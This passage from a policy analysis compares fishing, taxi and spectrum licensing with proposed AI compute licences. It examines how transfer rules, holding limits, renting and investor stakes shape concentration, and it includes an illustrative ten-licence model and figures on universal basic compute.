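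| US reserved spectrum (F block), 1997 | Small companies | Auction | Penalty for selling to large companies within 5 years; spectrum cap until 2003 | The government, through the auction | Three large carriers | 8 years for 59% to reach large companies |
| Singapore data-centre capacity, 2019 | Companies | Earlier approvals, then merit selection | Awards for particular proposals | Owners of existing sites | Mostly companies already there | No clear shift in 7 years |
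| US chip export licences, 2022 | Exporters | Case by case | No sale; each licence covers a particular recipient | Large approved buyers and some offshore data centres | Too early to tell | 4 years so far |

The type of holder does not explain all these differences. Individuals tend to hold licences for work that one person can do, such as fishing or driving a cab, while companies hold licences for networks that cost billions of dollars. Ownership of those networks would probably have become concentrated under any licensing rule. Comparisons within one trade, such as halibut fishing or taxis, are therefore more useful than comparisons between fishing and spectrum.

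### What changes when the holder is a company

A licence held by a person ends when that person dies, unless it passes to someone else first. Alaska issued 2,389 non-transferable permits, and the Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission's figures show that only 435 were left at the end of 2024. A company could have kept such a permit for as long as it stayed in business. A ban on transfer therefore gradually removes individual holders but can protect corporate ones indefinitely.

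Many personal licences also pass to someone other than the highest bidder. In the Commission's surveys from 1980 to 2024, about 38% of permit transfers were between relatives, as were half of those received by rural people living near their fishery. Family ties can keep a licence in a community when an outsider would pay more for it. A company has no such ties, and its managers normally have a duty to consider a good offer.

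Alaska's villages lost more permits through holders moving away than through sales. Companies can move their headquarters too, but their data centres stay where they are. One reform proposed in Alaska, according to National Fisherman, is a regional permit bank, which would hold permits for local people to use so that the permits would not leave when someone retired or moved away.

A buyer can also acquire a whole company along with its licences, as happened when American mobile carriers merged. A regulator that wants to limit concentration among companies therefore has to examine changes of control as well as licence transfers.

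A company can pool licences and spread its fixed costs over all of them, whereas a fisher who must be on board can work on only one boat at a time. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, because training costs a great deal and serving another customer costs little. Vipra and Korinek expect strong competition among models behind the frontier. If they are right, companies would have a reason to combine their compute even if no licence were required, and freely transferable licences would make combining easier.

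Cheaper borrowing gives companies a further advantage. If a company can borrow at 6% and a person at 10%, the person would have to earn two-thirds more from a licence each year to match the company's bid.

But companies can fail suddenly. When a fisher dies, usually only one permit needs a new holder, but when one New York taxi fleet failed, a single buyer acquired dozens of its medallions. Licences held by companies can therefore stay with the same owners for years and then change hands in a single sale, at a time when only a few buyers have enough cash.

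### How quickly licences change hands

On average, 8.4% of Alaska's permits changed hands each year from 1975 to 2012 (Saving Seafood, 2013). If every permit were equally likely to change hands each year, the share still with its first holder after n years would be 0.916ⁿ. That is about half (0.496) after eight years and 4% after 38.

It actually took nine years for half the permits to leave their first holders, and about 16% were still with them after 38 years. The early difference is larger than it looks, because turnover was above average in most of the first few years. If each year's actual transfers had been spread evenly across all permits, including new ones as the state issued them, first holders would have passed on half by the end of 1981 instead of the end of 1983.

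This is because some permits changed hands repeatedly while others stayed with their first holders. Of the 9,504 transfers made by the end of 1983, 5,478 were by first holders. The other 42% involved permits that had already changed hands. By 2024, the permits that had left their first holders had changed hands almost four times each on average.

Turnover could be uneven for several reasons. A newcomer who finds that fishing does not make money may sell quickly, while an established fisher may stay for 40 years. Some fisheries also attract buyers more than others. The count includes some transfers that brought in no new fisher, such as the 358 foreclosures by lenders, who then transferred nearly all of those permits again. Any disguised leases, in which a permit was given as a "gift" and later returned, would add more.

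Anyone reviewing a compute licence would therefore need to count how many first holders remain, not just how many transfers there have been.

### Whether compute behaves like fishing quota

Renting cloud capacity, like leasing quota, separates use from ownership. If a law prevented any company from owning more than 20% of frontier compute, a company at the limit could rent another 15% and use 35%. Large fishing companies in the Gulf of Mexico leased in much the same way to use more quota than they were allowed to own. A limit that covered only use would have the opposite gap, since a company could own 50% of the compute and comply by renting out most of it.

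The payments are less alike, because a fisher who leases quota pays for permission and supplies the boat, fuel and crew separately. A cloud customer's payment also covers the chips, building, electricity and staff. High cloud prices are therefore weak evidence that a licence has scarcity value. Only the part of the price above the normal cost of providing the service, including a normal return, could come from the licence.

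The tenants also differ in bargaining power. A hired skipper usually has little, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on compute and can choose among several suppliers. But some of those suppliers also develop competing models. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, warns that large technology companies could use their control of computing infrastructure to decide which companies succeed. A compute licence could increase that risk by stopping tenants from building their own data centres.

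Regulators could require licensed owners to serve competitors on fair terms. Vipra and Korinek suggest that the most advanced models may need similar rules on equal access, like those for public utilities. One precedent is the 1956 settlement that made AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, license its patents free of charge. Corrigan cites research finding that this increased later innovation outside telecommunications by 15%. However, a chip has limited capacity, unlike a patent, which any number of companies can use at once. If compute were scarce, someone would still have to decide which customers to serve first, even if owners had a duty to serve everyone.

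An investment partnership can resemble a Canadian fish processor's controlling agreement only if the investor gains control. In 2023, according to Vipra and Korinek, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Inflection AI, and Alphabet in Anthropic. Nvidia had stakes in Inflection AI and Cohere. OpenAI's non-profit parent then owned a majority of the business, so an outside investor could have a large share of the profits without formal control. A fish processor with a controlling agreement had much more power, because it could decide who got the licence next.

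Whether an investor breaks a limit on licence holdings can depend on how the regulator counts its stakes. Suppose the limit is three licences, and an investor holds two itself and owns 30% of each of three companies that hold one licence each. If the regulator counts only licences the investor controls, the total is two. If it counts stakes in proportion, the total is 2.9. If it counts every licence in which the investor has a significant stake, the total is five. The investor complies under the first two methods, even if contracts outside its shareholding let it veto the three companies' decisions. A good rule would therefore also cover contracts, including exclusive supply agreements and rights to approve a sale.

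A chip is more like a fishing boat than a fishing quota. It loses value much faster than a quota because chips and boats wear out or become obsolete, while the permission to use them can last. If the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold each year, a company that held 10% of it and bought nothing more would have 3.8% after one year and 1.5% after two. Its licence could keep its value, because the company could fill the same licensed space with new chips.

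How much of this advantage lasted would depend on how the licence was written. A licence for 100 megawatts would let its holder do more computing with each new generation of chips. A licence for a fixed number of H100-equivalents would cover a shrinking share of the total if the government kept raising that total. Halibut quota avoids this dilution because it is a percentage of the catch limit. A compute permit written as a percentage would also avoid it, and would protect the first holders' position best.

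### What an individually held compute licence could mean

A person could hold a licence as the officer responsible for a data centre or training run. The company could not operate without employing a qualified officer who had the authority to stop unsafe work. This could make it clearer who was accountable, but it would do little to spread ownership, because the company would still own the chips and could replace the officer.

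If the number of officers' licences were fixed, some of the scarcity value could go to the officers. A company that earned an extra $10 million a year because it had a licensed officer might pay up to that much above a normal salary to keep that person. But the company would have a reason to choose someone who rarely said no, and an officer whose job depended on the company's approval could become a nominee in practice.

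A licence could also name the person who controls the company and require new approval when control passes to someone else. That person's death or retirement would then trigger a review, which it normally doesn't under a company licence. Alaska's halibut rules do something similar when a company with the right to hire skippers gains a new shareholder. But many large companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, have no single controlling shareholder. Requiring one would favour companies controlled by their founders, or encourage others to name a figurehead.

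The most radical version would give everyone a personal entitlement to compute. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which each person would receive a slice of the computing power behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. They could use it, resell it or donate it to research, according to TechSpot, which says he gave no further details. Business Insider reports that he thought a slice might become more valuable than money, because its holder would own part of the model's productivity.

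The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and has about 8.2 billion people, so an equal division would have given each person about 21 hours of one H100 a year, worth about $43 at $2 an hour. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents alone would have provided less than two hours each, worth under $4. If the United States had divided the three-quarters of the world's compute located there among its 340 million residents, each would have received about 390 hours, worth roughly $770. Compute is growing quickly, but its price per hour would probably fall as supply increased, so the value of each person's share would grow more slowly than the number of hours.

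Slices this small are useless for frontier training unless someone combines them. A training run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold takes roughly 70 million H100-hours, more than three million people's yearly slices under the worldwide division. A broker who bought that many slices could decide which model to train, and the sellers would receive only money. Universal basic compute would therefore spread the income from compute much more reliably than control over it.

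Even the income might not stay spread out if people could sell their entitlement permanently. Those who needed cash most would probably sell first, and their children would get nothing. If people could sell only one year's share at a time, they would receive a new one every year. Companies might still end up using nearly all the compute, but they would have to keep paying for it.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, give a reason to care about this income. In their model, production requires both cognitive work and physical capital, which includes compute and robots. Once AI can do all the essential cognitive work, physical capital becomes the bottleneck and its share of income gradually rises towards 100%. They conclude that redistribution will reduce inequality in such an economy only if it covers ownership of this capital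 or the income from it.

They favour either universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of productive assets, or a basic income paid for by taxes on capital. Ownership is already very unequal. They cite a Gini index (0 means equality, 1 means one person has everything) above 0.9 for shares in American public companies, compared with 0.75 for wealth in general. But they deliberately leave people's preferences and market structure out of their framework, so it cannot show how many people would sell their shares. They also treat income from foreign-owned compute as going abroad. A country with little compute of its own would have little to distribute unless it could tax the foreign owners.

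Altman has since moved towards shared ownership in a broader sense. In early 2025 he was open to a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025). In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a public wealth fund, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports. In the same paper, OpenAI argued that taking part in the AI economy should not depend on access to the most powerful models, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Altman said some weeks later that he believed less in universal basic income than he once had, and Weeks quotes him proposing collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else".

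*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) reports that in July Altman proposed giving 5% of OpenAI's shares to an American sovereign wealth fund. A fund would prevent individuals from selling their stakes cheaply, because it would hold the shares for them. But OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, so this stake would give the public a claim on a large user of compute, not on the companies that own most of it.

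Governments can also own compute and lend it out. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposed American research resource that would offer computing and data through a single portal, and a European programme that opens public supercomputers to AI developers. Users of these schemes have no permanent share to sell, so sales cannot concentrate ownership. But officials decide who gets access, much as they do when they award licences on merit.

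### Ten licences over ten years

An invented regime shows how transfer rules could change who holds compute licences. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and rests on these assumptions:

- The government gives one identical licence free to each of ten companies, two large and eight small. It never changes the total, and demand and technology stay the same.
- Each licence earns a large company an extra $12 million a year and any other company $10 million, however many licences the company has. At a discount rate of 8%, a permanent licence is worth $150 million or $125 million.
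- One small company leaves at the end of each of the first eight years. The large companies and any newcomers stay.
- Plenty of newcomers are willing to enter, and every bidder can borrow what it needs. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The large companies do not collude, and they take turns winning when their bids tie.
- No company rents compute from another, and licences are the only way in.
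- Where licences expire, each small company's first licence ends when it leaves, and the large companies' first licences end in years 9 and 10 and go back to them at auction. Replacement licences last ten years, and holders cannot sell them. A ten-year licence is worth $80.5 million to a large company and $67.1 million to a newcomer.

The payments below are simple totals, not adjusted for when they occur.

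| Rule | Licences held after ten years | HHI | Newcomers | Total paid for licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free transfer | 5 and 5 | 5,000 | 0 | $1,200 million, to departing companies |
| Free transfer, with a limit of three each | 3, 3 and four companies with 1 | 2,200 | 4 | $1,075 million, to departing companies |
| Expiry and re-auction | 5 and 5 | 5,000 | 0 | $805 million, to the government |
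| Expiry and re-auction, with a limit of three each | 3, 3 and four companies with 1 | 2,200 | 4 | $711 million, to the government |
| No transfer, but companies can be bought | 5 and 5 | 5,000 | 0 | $1,200 million, to departing companies' owners |
| No transfer or takeover; lapsed licences reissued free | Ten companies with 1 | 1,000 | 8 | Nothing; each newcomer gains $125 million |

Re-auctioning the licences changes only who gets the money, because the large companies can still outbid everyone else. Other companies keep licences only if there is a holding limit or a ban on transfers that also covers takeovers. But if the government banned transfers and takeovers and did not reissue lapsed licences, only the two large companies would remain, with a fifth of the original licensed capacity between them.

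Spreading licences out reduces the total profit from them in this example. The ten licences together earn an extra $120 million a year if the large companies hold them all, $112 million with a limit of three per company, and $104 million if each company has one. As with spectrum, whether the public also loses depends on whether the large companies' higher profit comes from efficiency or from weaker competition.

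The holding limit also makes no visible difference at first. Under free transfer, with or without the limit, the large companies have three licences each after four years and the HHI is 2,200. Without the limit, the HHI rises to 5,000 over the next four years. Reviewers in year 4 would therefore find the same holdings under both rules and might conclude that the limit was unnecessary.

Changing the assumptions can reverse the results. If newcomers could earn $13 million a year from a licence, they would outbid the large companies for all eight, and free transfer would leave ten companies with one each. Under the limit of three, if companies could rent compute, the two large ones could rent all of the four newcomers' capacity. Each would then use five licences' worth of compute, and the limit would affect only who received the rent.

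Requiring the ten holders to be individuals would create a different problem, because companies could control the licences through the holders they backed. At Alaska's average rate of turnover, about six of the ten licences would have changed hands within ten years, and the official HHI could still be 1,000. But renting 300,000 H100s, roughly the capacity of Colossus 1, costs about $5.3 billion a year at $2 an hour. Almost no one could pay that without a company's backing, and the backer would probably want a say in how the licence was used and who received it next. If the same two companies each backed five of the holders, the HHI measured by control would be 5,000.
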